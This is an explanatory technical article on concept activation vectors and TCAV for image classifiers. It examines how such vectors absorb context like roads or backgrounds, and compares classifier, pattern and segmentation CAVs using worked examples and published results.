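# Whether concept attribution methods capture the concept or its context in images

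## What do concept attribution methods measure, and what counts as context?

Concept attribution methods explain the output of an image classifier or detector by rating the importance of concepts, which are properties or objects that people can name and label in images, such as "striped" or "wheel". Older methods rate individual pixels instead. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) argue for the change with a medical example: a pathologist wants to know whether larger cell nuclei would alter a diagnosis, and a map of influential pixels does not show this. The methods need a representation of the concept inside the network, usually a concept activation vector (CAV). This is a direction in the network's internal activations that the analyst computes from example images. The vector is named after the label on those examples, but the procedure does not guarantee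 that it represents the labeled concept.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) computed a vector for "car" in ResNet50, a widely used classifier that sorts images into 1,000 classes. To see what the vector represented, they started from random images and adjusted the pixels until the network's internal numbers matched the vector as closely as possible. The resulting images contained road and vegetation. When they ranked real photographs by similarity to the vector, whole street scenes with cars, road and buildings ranked highest. Anyone who uses this vector to measure how much "car" matters to an output will therefore measure the influence of roads as well.

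### From an image to activations

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. The first layer slides many filters, which are small grids of weights, over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and a further step typically sets negative sums to zero. Each filter thus produces a two-dimensional map, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Each later layer runs its own filters over all the channels from the layer before it. Colours and textures tend to be easiest to identify in early layers, and objects in later ones.

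A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for an image. In a convolutional layer, they form a block of channels × height × width. For a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, the last stage of ResNet50 produces 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 numbers, or 100,352 numbers.

Each position in a channel depends on a limited area of the input image, called its receptive field. With 3-by-3 filters, this area is 3 by 3 pixels after one layer, 5 by 5 after two and 7 by 7 after three. It grows much faster if layers skip positions, and deep in the network it can span the whole image. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of the field, notes that positions in a channel still correspond roughly to patches of the input. But the number stored at a wheel's position may also carry information about the tarmac under the wheel and the bodywork above it.

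Any layer divides the network into two parts. In the notation of Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, g turns the image x into activations and h turns the activations into the output, so that

f(x) = h(g(x)).

The concept vector v lies in the space of the activations g(x), which h takes as input. An analyst can move the activations slightly along v and see how the output of h changes.

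### The TCAV procedure

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard method of this kind, TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Their running example is an analyst who wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras.

The analyst first collects a probe dataset, which contains photographs of striped things and random photographs for comparison. These images need not come from the data that trained the network, and "striped" need not be one of its classes. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The analyst then runs both groups through g and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The CAV is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

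Next comes a set of zebra photographs, the auditing dataset. For each photograph x the analyst computes the concept sensitivity, the rate at which the zebra output changes when the activations move slightly along v:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(g(x) + εv) − h(g(x))] / ε = ∇h(g(x)) · v.

Here h is the output for the class "zebra" alone. The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which that output changes with each activation, and the dot product sums these rates, weighted by the components of v. If S(x) is positive, moving the activations slightly toward "striped" would raise the "zebra" output for this photograph.

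The last step is a count. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images).

If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive S, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept that raises the output very slightly in every image scores 1, while one that raises it strongly in only half of them scores 0.5. Kim and colleagues treat 0.5 as no effect and test whether a concept's score differs significantly from it.

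Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested a "dog" vector against all 1,000 classes of ResNet50. Dog breeds scored around 0.7 and most other classes near 0.5. Such figures may not be comparable across papers, because two measures that can give different results are both called the TCAV score. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed it over images that contain the concept, as did Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) in *Navigating Neural Space*, whereas Kim and colleagues computed it over images of the class. For the pair "dog" and "goldfish", the first version nudges pictures of dogs and the second nudges pictures of goldfish.

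### Three ways to fit the vector

Kim and colleagues' recipe gives a classifier CAV. Write a⁺ for the activations of an image with the concept and a⁻ for those of an image without it. One common version, logistic regression, picks the vector v and an offset b that minimise

L(v, b) = −mean log σ(v·a⁺ + b) − mean log(1 − σ(v·a⁻ + b)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls whenever the two groups become easier to tell apart. It makes no difference to the loss whether the cue that separates them lies on the car or on the road.

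A pattern CAV, which Pahde and colleagues proposed, dispenses with the classifier. For yes/no labels it is simply the difference between two averages:

v = mean(a⁺) − mean(a⁻).

They argue that a classifier's weights are chosen to separate the groups, and that the direction that separates them best need not be the one along which the concept moves the activations. They illustrate this with simulated activations of two numbers each, in which the concept shifts the points along one axis and noise spreads them along a slanted line. The classifier's vector tilts away from the axis, which reduces the effect of the noise, while the difference of averages stays on the axis. This is a fair point about noise unrelated to the label, but road in photographs of cars is correlated with the label. It appears more often in one group than in the other, so it raises one average and the difference includes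 it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues accordingly describe pattern CAVs as capturing everything that correlates with the concept, and they found the pictures from pattern and classifier CAVs mostly indistinguishable.

The segmentation CAV needs more from the analyst, namely masks that mark where the concept lies in each image. At each position (i, j) of the layer, the products of weights and activations add up over the channels c to a local score,

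φ(i, j) = Σ_c v(c, i, j) · a(c, i, j),

and the fit chooses v so that σ(φ(i, j)) comes close to 1 inside the mask and to 0 outside it. A patch of road in a photograph of a car now counts as a negative example, which neither of the other two methods can arrange. An early form is Net2Vec, from Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*. It first reduces every channel to on or off, "on" being the top 0.5 per cent of that channel's values, and then learns one weight per channel.

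Using one weight per channel restricts what the vector can represent. Kim and colleagues instead flatten the activations into one list, so each channel gets a separate weight at every position, and the vector can mean "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues found that such position-specific vectors do occur. To avoid them, Graziani and colleagues pool each channel over its positions into a single number before fitting the vector.

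### Scores for a class and heatmaps for an image

A TCAV score describes a network's behaviour over a whole class and does not correspond to a location in any image. A heatmap describes a single image, and the term "heatmap" is used for two different things.

A saliency map colours each pixel by how sensitive the class output is to it. Nicolson and colleagues remark that it does not show what the network responds to at those pixels. A bright patch on a wheel could come from its roundness, its blackness or its contact with the ground. A concept heatmap starts from the concept vector instead. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' version, each position gets the local score φ(i, j) plus an equal share of the offset b, so the map sums exactly to the linear concept score v·g(x) + b. The heatmap shows how much each position contributes to the concept score, but it carries no information about the class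 output because the calculation does not use h, the second half of the network.

Kim and colleagues compared class-wide TCAV scores with saliency maps in an experiment where the right answer was roughly known. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption into each, and trained four networks on versions of the data in which the captions were wrong to differing degrees. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each one relied on the caption. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this result. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps from two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

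The caption experiment is good but limited evidence for TCAV. Kim and colleagues fitted the caption vectors to images in which all the pixels outside the caption were randomly shuffled, so the vectors had no natural surroundings to pick up. The experiment supports the step from vector to class output. For a concept like "car", the step from label to vector is the doubtful one, because the example images also show streets.

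### What counts as context

Context is whatever in an image is not the concept but tends to occur with it. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower notion, background, defined as everything outside the object that carries the concept. In its example, a fox should still be a fox whether it is on a road or in a field. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) treats "background" and "context" as synonyms, but its example is a cat on a fluffy sofa next to a dog, and few people would call the dog background. Distinguishing four kinds of context is useful because a test that exposes one can miss another.

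Background in the strict sense is the setting, such as the pasture behind a horse or the water around a boat. Researchers have measured this kind of context the most, and probes rely on it.

Context can also be a separate object that often appears with the class, as arms often appear holding dumbbells in photographs. Using pictures from a search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Earlier work had hinted at this when an image generated to look like a dumbbell to a network included an arm holding it.

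The third kind of context is the object to which the concept belongs. For "wheel", this is the rest of the car, which is awkward to handle because it touches the wheel in nearly every photograph. Cutting out the car and pasting it in front of a forest changes the background but not this context. What counts as context also depends on the concept being tested. Wheels are part of the concept "car", so a "car" vector that responds to wheels is less wrong than one that responds to the road.

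Image artefacts, the last kind of context, are traces of how people took or processed the picture. Some of the skin lesion photographs in the ISIC2019 dataset show sticking plasters, rulers or marks from a skin marker. Pahde and colleagues added an artificial artefact by stamping a time on 1 per cent of the melanoma images, to encourage a network to learn the stamp as a shortcut. They treat the artefact as the concept and the lesion as its context.

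A person can separate an object or part, such as a wheel, from its context by tracing its outline. This is harder for scenes and textures. Broden, the labelled collection that Fong and Vedaldi used, gave them 1,189 usable concepts, but only 682 had masks; scenes and textures were labelled only for the whole image. If the concept is "bedroom", the bed, the lamp and the wallpaper all seem to belong to it, and it is hard to say what would count as context. Materials do have masks in Broden, but the mask for "wood" on a table covers the table, and it is unclear whether the table's shape is then context. Some properties have no specific location in the image. Pahde and colleagues created such a concept by brightening a fifth of the X-ray images in one class.

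Surface properties are a further complication because two of them can occupy the same pixels. Nicolson and colleagues describe a vector that encodes both "striped" and "red", which they call entanglement. In a picture of a red striped shirt, no mask can separate the stripes from the red, and a heatmap that highlights only the shirt is compatible with a vector for either.

### Three questions that look like one

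Much of the literature discusses whether a network "has learned" a concept. This phrase can cover three separate claims: that the vector represents the concept (concept alignment), that the network uses what the vector represents (faithfulness to the network), and that the heatmap falls on the concept (localisation).

*FastCAV* (2025), which proposes a faster way to compute CAVs, states the common inference that a network has learned a concept by a certain layer if the concept's examples can be separated from random images in that layer's activations. Separation alone doesn't establish any of the three claims. Even a vector that represents the concept perfectly doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. As Schwalbe and colleagues observe, a network that passed the image on unchanged would still hold all the information about the concept, because people can find the concept in the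 image. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) relay the same caution about probing classifiers in general, that the network may not rely on the features the classifier detects.

A vector can represent a concept even when the network's output does not depend on that concept. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the first rising with the amount of wheel in the image and the second with the amount of road, and the output for "minivan" equals the second. The vector v = (1, 0) then represents only "wheel", but the gradient is (0, 1), so S = 0 in every image.

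Now suppose that the analyst fits the "wheel" vector on photographs in which wheels nearly always stand on a road, and gets v = (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 0.8 in every image and the TCAV score is 1. The score is correct for this direction, since the output does rise along it, but it would be wrong to conclude that wheels raise the output, because adding wheels to the image would change nothing.

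A heatmap can fall on the concept even if the vector represents something else or the model's output doesn't depend on the concept. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' study, the segmentation CAV for "car" produced heatmaps spread fairly evenly over the cars, but the photographs closest to that vector showed shiny metal parts. The vector may therefore represent something closer to "polished metal", a property that many cars share with many other things. In the toy network, a heatmap for v = (1, 0) could mark every wheel exactly, even though the output depends only on road.

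A heatmap that extends onto the road is just as ambiguous, because the vector may have picked up road from the analyst's example photographs, or the network itself may mix road into what it computes about cars. Schwalbe and colleagues propose to distinguish these cases by refitting the vector on images with random backgrounds. If the vector then performs better on the backgrounds where it had done poorly, the bias came from the example images. If it still does poorly, that can point to the network.

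## How does a concept vector come to encode the surroundings of a concept?

A method for fitting a concept vector uses two groups of activations, one from images with the concept, such as "car", and one from images without it. It has no other information about what the analyst means by "car", so anything more common in one group than in the other can shape the vector.

A concept vector trained with the logistic loss can start to encode the concept's surroundings from the first training step. Suppose gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, starts from v = 0 and b = 0. Every image then gets a probability of one half, and the first change to the vector is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average activations, which is the pattern CAV.

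Later steps add and subtract the activations of whole photographs, giving more weight to those that the current vector classifies badly. The finished classifier CAV is therefore a weighted sum of these activations. The contribution from road tends to cancel out only if the photographs without cars contain about as much road as those with cars.

Whether a concept vector encodes the concept's surroundings depends on which comparison images the analyst chooses. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected pattern CAV as the mean activation of the concept images minus the mean activation of the non-concept images, and notes that the choice of non-concept images is rather arbitrary. Pictures of cars contain more road than random photographs do, but no more than pictures of empty streets, so analysts will get different "car" vectors from these two comparison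 groups.

### More activations than images

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted each concept vector on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. For all 148 concepts they tried, logistic regression classified every training image correctly. The size of the layer almost guarantees this result. Perfect separation requires a vector v and a number b such that v·a + b is positive for one group and negative for the other, where a is an image's activations. One way to achieve this is to make v·a + b equal exactly +1 or −1 for each image, which gives 100 equations. The vector v has 100,352 weights, one for each activation in the layer. Unless some image's activations are a linear combination of the others', the equations have a solution for any labels, even random ones.

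The equations also have many solutions, because 100 equations leave more than 100,000 dimensions free. One solution may depend mostly on bodywork and another mostly on tarmac, yet both fit the training images equally well. The optimisation algorithm determines which one training finds, for reasons unrelated to cars. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the two groups, while Adam, a popular variant that adapts its step size for each weight, gives noticeably different vectors.

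Pooling each channel over its positions reduces the number of weights to 2,048. That is still twenty times the number of images, so the solution still isn't unique, but pooling removes many ways to separate the images by accident. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that flattened activations are more prone to spurious correlations for this reason.

Accidental separation and context are different problems, however. An accident in one sample of 100 images, such as three of the cars being photographed at dusk, will not recur in the next sample, and its influence shrinks as the sample grows. *α-TCAV* (2026), a theoretical study, shows that for the usual kinds of CAV, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of images. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) measured a decline close to this rate for differences of means on census data. Roads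 do recur in the next sample, so more photographs of cars on roads make the vector more stable without reducing the influence of roads, and a test on new photographs of the same kind will not expose the problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted vectors without any images of the concept, and these classified 74 per cent of test images correctly, against 81 per cent for ordinary vectors.

### What the network mixes before the fit

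In the cases so far, the concept vector encodes context because the fit combines separate information about the car and the road. The network may also have combined this information before the fit, through its receptive fields.

Suppose a filter in a late layer has positive weights on one channel that responds to dark discs and on another that responds to flat grey surfaces just below them. Its output is highest for a wheel standing on tarmac, and that output is a single number at the wheel's position. No weight on this filter's output channel can keep the wheel's contribution and discard the tarmac's. A mask doesn't help, because the position lies inside the wheel's outline. A segmentation CAV can penalise a response to road at positions beside the car, but it can't separate the two contributions within a single number.

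The usual choice of layer makes this worse. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) note that analysts commonly use the penultimate layer, since later layers have larger receptive fields and capture more abstract concepts. A receptive field large enough for one position to respond to a whole car also takes in the car's surroundings.

Position in the frame is another kind of context. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, but they can still encode position because most convolutional layers pad their input with a border of zeros so that a filter can be centred on the outermost pixels. For example, a 3-by-3 filter whose weights are all 1, applied to a blank image whose pixels are all 1, outputs 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge, where three weights meet zeros, and 4 in a corner, where five do. The output therefore marks the edges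 and corners of a blank image, and filters in the next layer can detect a corner as they would any other pattern.

*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) tested how far location information reaches from the image edge by adding a border around the images and widening it until the networks could no longer classify location. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, two networks with large receptive fields, could still classify location far from the edge. Filters trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, carried the information further inward than random filters did.

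In concept heatmaps produced by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the photograph. The researchers think the corners may serve to detect sky, and hence an outdoor scene, but a sky detector should respond across the whole sky. They suspect that padding lets the network treat a corner differently from the sky beside it. This remains a conjecture, and there is a simpler explanation. A flattened vector can give the corner a large weight even without padding. Pooled vectors can't, and they were much less prone to the pattern, so the simpler explanation probably accounts for a good part of it.

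### Two channels, worked in full

A layer with two activations can show where the weights of a concept vector come from. In this example, channel 1 encodes the concept and channel 2 encodes the context. Each activation is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if not, plus independent noise with variance 0.25. In the probe dataset, the context appears in 90 per cent of the images with the concept and 10 per cent of the images without it.

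The average activations are (1, 0.9) for images with the concept and (0, 0.1) for images without it. The pattern CAV is the difference, (1, 0.8), or (0.78, 0.62) when scaled to length 1. The second number is large because the context predicts the label nearly as well as the concept does.

For the classifier CAV, the linear discriminant is a convenient stand-in, since it has a simple formula and logistic regression does not. When the channels vary independently within each group, as here, it divides each channel's difference of means by that channel's variance within a group. For channel 1, the variance is just the noise, 0.25. Channel 2 also varies because the context is sometimes missing, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and gives 0.34. So

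v ∝ (1 / 0.25, 0.8 / 0.34) = (4, 2.35),

which scales to (0.86, 0.51). The classifier gives the context somewhat less weight than the pattern does, because the context is a less reliable sign, but it still gives it a lot. Throwing the context away would cost it accuracy: with noise in the concept channel, a second sign helps.

If a network like the one in the earlier "minivan" example outputs only channel 2, its concept sensitivity in every image is the second component of the concept vector, which is 0.62 for the pattern CAV and 0.51 for the discriminant. Both vectors therefore give a TCAV score of 1, even though the concept has no influence on the output.

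The following table varies the conditions.

| Context in images with / without the concept | Noise variance, channels 1 and 2 | Pattern CAV | Linear discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.25 and 0.25 | (0.78, 0.62) | (0.86, 0.51) |
| 90% / 10% | 0.01 and 0.01 | (0.78, 0.62) | (1.00, 0.08) |
| 90% / 10% | 1 and 0.01 | (0.78, 0.62) | (0.12, 0.99) |
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 and 0.25 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

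With very little noise, the concept channel alone almost determines the label, and the discriminant's context weight falls to 0.08. This vector is excellent by most standards, but the TCAV score is still 1 because it depends only on sign, and 0.08 is positive, just like 0.62. In the third row, the concept channel is noisy and the context channel is clean, as might happen with a small object in front of a uniform background, and the discriminant encodes almost only context.

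The last row shows the effect of balancing the context across the probe dataset. The difference of means in channel 2 disappears, and both vectors point along the concept. This holds on average; a real sample will not be perfectly balanced. Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the pattern CAV as

Σ⁺/n⁺ + Σ⁻/n⁻,

where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariances of the activations in the two groups and n⁺ and n⁻ the numbers of images. With 50 images in each group and balanced context, the context weight has a standard deviation of 0.14 around zero. Any single fit gives a slightly positive or slightly negative weight, and the network that depends only on channel 2 then scores 1 or 0. Over many fits the average comes to about 0.5, which is why analysts repeat the procedure with different random images.

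Repeating the fit doesn't help when the context is unbalanced. The weight before scaling is then 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so a fit with the opposite sign would be nearly seven standard deviations away. The analyst gets a score of 1 every time, and the result passes a significance test.

### When a classifier subtracts context

In the table, classifiers give context a positive weight or none. They can also give it a negative one. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) sets out the simplest case, in which the first channel contains the signal plus a disturbance, and the second contains the disturbance alone:

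x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The same work calls d, which is unrelated to the label, a suppressor; others call it a distractor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) suggests that in images it could be lighting, weather or an object that partly hides the one of interest. Suppose s is "wheel", channel 1 responds to both wheels and darkness, and channel 2 responds only to darkness. A classifier can recover s exactly by computing x₁ − x₂. Its vector is (1, −1), so the weight on the darkness channel is as large as the weight on the channel that responds to wheels.

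The classifier CAV detects wheels well but is a poor description of what wheels do to the activations. Adding a wheel raises channel 1 and doesn't change channel 2, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). The pattern CAV gives exactly this direction, because darkness is equally common in both groups and cancels out in the difference of means. For a network whose output depends only on darkness, the pattern CAV correctly gives a sensitivity of zero. The classifier CAV, scaled to length 1, gives −0.71 in every image and a TCAV score of 0, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that wheels consistently lower the output.

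The tilt can be much larger. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) treats the general case x₁ = a₁s + d₁ρ and x₂ = d₂ρ, where ρ is the distractor. The weights that cancel it are

w = (1/a₁, −d₁/(a₁d₂)).

If the second channel contains only a faint copy of the distractor, that channel needs a large weight to cancel the strong copy in the first. With a₁ = d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.1, the vector is (1, −10), which is almost at right angles to the concept. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) concludes more generally that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights.

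Researchers in brain imaging met this problem earlier. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes a solution that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. The result, which they called a pattern to distinguish it from the weights, or filter, shows how each channel varies with the model's output. In the wheel example, the covariance matrix has var(s) + var(d) in the upper left corner and var(d) everywhere else, so multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (var(s), 0), which no longer includes the darkness.

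In the first example, however, the same operation increases the weight on context, because it turns the discriminant (0.86, 0.51) back into the pattern (0.78, 0.62).

### The case for pattern CAVs

Pahde and colleagues applied the distinction between filters and patterns to concept vectors. They prove that noise in a channel leaves the expected pattern CAV unchanged if the noise is independent of the concept label. They also show that rescaling a channel changes a classifier CAV in the wrong direction. Multiplying every value in a channel by 1,000 also multiplies the concept's effect on that channel, and the pattern CAV's weight for it, by 1,000. An unregularised logistic regression instead divides its weight by 1,000, because its predictions depend only on the product of weight and activation.

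Pahde and colleagues' main experiment tested whether this makes a difference in real networks. To get a known concept direction, they made pairs of images that differ only in the concept, such as a skin lesion with and without a stamped time, or a hand X-ray with and without extra brightness. Their third dataset, FunnyBirds, consists of computer-generated birds. They defined ten classes by one body part each and chose the other parts at random. To remove a concept, they randomised the part that defines the class. The difference between the activations of the two images in a pair is the true direction for that image. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and each CAV, averaged over the images, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older and simpler network than ResNet50.

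Pattern CAVs were significantly closer to the true direction of the concept than classifier CAVs from a support vector machine, in every layer and on all three datasets. The classifier CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations before the fit improved the classifier CAVs, but they were still farther from the true direction than the pattern CAVs. The experiment shows that in a trained network, the direction that best separates the images can differ from the direction of the concept, so choosing the vector that classifies images more accurately can mean choosing the one farther from the concept's direction.

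Pahde and colleagues also tested how the choice of CAV affects TCAV. In a two-dimensional simulation, they designed an artefact to have no effect on a classifier's output. The pattern CAV correctly gave a sensitivity of zero throughout, while the classifier CAV's sensitivity changed with the angle of the noise. In the FunnyBirds experiment, the concept should have affected the output, because the networks had to use the part that defined the class. Pattern CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, while classifier CAVs fell short in two. This second test is weaker evidence than it appears, because it treats a score of 0 as equal to a score of 1 and includes no concept that the network should ignore, so a vector contaminated with context would not score worse.

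In a last set of experiments, Pahde and colleagues used the vectors to repair networks, retraining each network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the artefact's CAV. In VGG16, the stamped time had received 62 per cent of the relevance in heatmaps of the network's output. This fell to 26 per cent with the pattern CAV, but only to between 54 and 60 per cent with four types of classifier CAV. In ResNet18, the share fell only from 30 per cent to 28 or 29, whichever vector was used. On the X-rays with the artefact, ResNet18 was more accurate after correction with two of the classifier CAVs (73 and 74 per cent) than with the pattern CAV (67 per cent). Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may correlate with the artefact in the X-rays.

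### The case against

Pahde and colleagues define a distractor as information unrelated to the concept label, and their proof covers only distractors. It therefore applies to the darkness in the wheel example but not to the road in photographs of cars, which is related to the label.

In their own simulation, the artefact occurred in only one of two classes, and they fitted the vectors on images from that class alone, with and without the artefact. If they had compared images with the artefact to images from both classes, the difference of means would have included part of the difference between the classes. The output depends on that difference, so even the pattern CAV would have attributed to the artefact an effect on the output that it does not have. The main experiment also does not involve a concept with familiar surroundings, such as a car on a road.

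Erogullari and colleagues started from pattern CAVs and found that, in photographs of celebrities, concepts that often occur together got similar vectors, such as "beard" and "necktie", which both appear mostly in pictures of men. When they used the "necktie" vector to alter a face with an image generator, it could also add a moustache. They attribute this to fitting each vector separately, as both pattern and classifier CAVs do, and propose fitting several together with a penalty that pushes them towards right angles. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that importance scores can therefore make a concept the network never used appear important if it correlates with one the network did use. The network that depends only on channel 2 is an example.

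The cosine measure that favours pattern CAVs in the main experiment gives mixed results in the two-channel example. The true direction is (1, 0), so the first number of each vector in the table is its cosine similarity to that direction. In the first row, the classifier CAV scores 0.86 and the pattern CAV 0.78. The classifier CAV scores much higher than the pattern CAV when both channels are clean, and much lower when only the context channel is clean. In the wheel example, the pattern CAV scores 1 and the classifier CAV 0.71.

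Real layers probably contain both situations at once, because wide receptive fields let context leak into the channels that respond to the concept. Suppose channel 1 contains the concept plus half the context, with the context again at 90 and 10 per cent. The pattern CAV is then (0.87, 0.50). The discriminant adds context when the noise variance is 0.25, giving (0.94, 0.33), but subtracts it when the variance is 0.01, giving (0.94, −0.34). For the network that depends only on channel 2, the classifier's TCAV score therefore falls from 1 to 0, although only the noise variance has changed.

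In practice, pattern and classifier CAVs are often more similar than the dispute suggests. Schnoor and colleagues show that the vector from ridge regression, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, approaches the pattern CAV as the penalty grows. The *FastCAV* vector is half the pattern CAV when the two groups are the same size. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used no penalty and still found a surprisingly high average similarity between pattern and classifier CAVs. Differences of means remain in use in *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing concept-based saliency maps, on the grounds that they withstand perturbations better than classifiers do. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) compares both kinds of vector in heatmaps for object detectors.

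Pattern CAVs are the better choice if the analyst can balance the context in the probe dataset. The context then cancels out of the difference of means, even if the concept's channel also carries some of it, whereas a classifier may still give the context a negative weight to reduce noise. Without balance, neither method reliably removes the context, and which one includes more of it depends on noise levels that the analyst usually doesn't know.

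## How much of a concept probe's accuracy comes from the background?

A classifier CAV comes from a linear classifier, also called a concept probe. Researchers often cite the probe's accuracy on new images as evidence that the vector represents the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues list eight papers that do this, and they tested the practice by training probes on photographs that don't contain the concept.

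### A "car" probe trained without cars

The 148 concepts in the study are kinds of object from Broden, each of which appears in at least 150 images and fills at least 1 per cent of the image area. The test set for each was 200 new images, half of them with the concept, so guessing gives 50 per cent. For "car", the procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with cars and 50 without.
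2. Apply it to further photographs without cars, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from the 50 car-free photographs of step 1.
4. Test both probes on the same new photographs.

The ordinary probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy over the 148 concepts, and the second probes averaged 74 per cent. The vectors of the two probes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. The false positives for "car" showed roads and buildings, those for "building" often showed sky, and those for "dog" showed other animals.

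The 74 per cent is enough to discredit accuracy as a test of concept alignment, since a probe that has learned only what streets look like can score as well as a decent car probe. It is harder to say how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from context. Concept and context are largely redundant as cues, so the fact that the second probes reach 24 of the 31 points above chance does not mean that context accounts for three quarters of the accuracy. In the first row of the two-channel example above, the context channel alone classifies 77 per cent of images correctly, the concept channel alone 84 per cent, and the two together 89 per cent. Context alone therefore reaches 27 of the 39 points above chance, and the concept alone reaches 34.

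The false positives for "dog" include other animals, which are not context in the sense used here. A probe trained on them probably responds to features they share with dogs, such as fur and eyes. Its vector would be too broad, which is a different fault from responding to the lawn.

Some false positives may also contain the concept. A photograph counts as free of cars if nobody labelled a car in it, and the second step selects the photographs from this group that the probe classifies as containing one. If 1 per cent of these photographs do show a car, and the first probe is right about 81 per cent of photographs both with and without cars, it selects 81 per cent of the photographs with unlabelled cars and 19 per cent of the rest. A car then appears in 4 per cent of the false positives, or 2 in 50. If the labels miss cars in 5 per cent of the photographs, the number rises to 9 in 50. Missing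 labels on that scale could account for part of the 74 per cent, but hardly for most of it.

The cosine similarity is weaker evidence than the accuracy. False positives score highly along the first vector by definition, so a vector fitted to them will tend to point the same way whatever the first one represents. Both probes also use the same 50 comparison photographs. If all three groups consisted of random photographs, the difference-of-means vectors would be m₁ − m₀ and m₂ − m₀, where each m is a group's average. The shared m₀ would contribute about half of each vector's squared length, so the expected cosine would be about 0.5. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compare the 0.62 with pairs of concepts from similar settings, such as "sink" and "toilet" at 0.44, but this baseline is fair only if those vectors also shared comparison photographs. The 74 per cent accuracy doesn't have this problem,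 because if the first vector were noise, the second probe would have been right half the time.

The second probe also suggests a repair. If u is its vector, scaled to length 1, subtracting the component of v along u gives

v′ = v − (v·u)u.

At a cosine of 0.62, this subtraction removes 38 per cent of the squared length of v. Images generated from the corrected "car" vector showed far less road and vegetation, and the corrected vectors gave clearer pictures of most concepts, though this evidence is only visual. For "dog", the subtraction would presumably also remove features of dogs, since u comes from photographs of other animals.

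### Three measures that do not depend on ordinary accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of concept alignment. The first, hard accuracy, is the probe's accuracy after the concept has moved to a new background. With m equal to 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere, the new image is

x̃ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r,

where r is a random photograph without the concept and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A probe that depends on pasture to detect horses should fail on such images.

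The localisation score, which they call the segmentation score, is the share of a concept heatmap's positive values that lies on the concept:

S = mean over images of [ Σ_(i,j) m(i, j) · φ⁺(i, j) / Σ_(i,j) φ⁺(i, j) ],

where φ⁺ is the heatmap value at a position if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Because of the division, the score depends on where the positive values lie and not on how large they are.

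Augmentation robustness concerns changes to the image that leave the concept in place. If T is such a change and Δ = g(x) − g(T(x)) is its effect on the activations, then

R = 1 − mean( |v·Δ| / ‖Δ‖ ).

R is 1 if a change to the image moves the activations at right angles to the concept vector and 0 if it moves them exactly along it. The changes were horizontal flips, conversion to grey, added noise and random backgrounds.

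The table gives their main results, averaged over five repetitions. "Pooled" means one weight per channel instead of one for each channel at each position. The mixed vector is the average of the classifier CAV and the segmentation CAV.

| Vector | Accuracy | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Localisation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
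| Pattern | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
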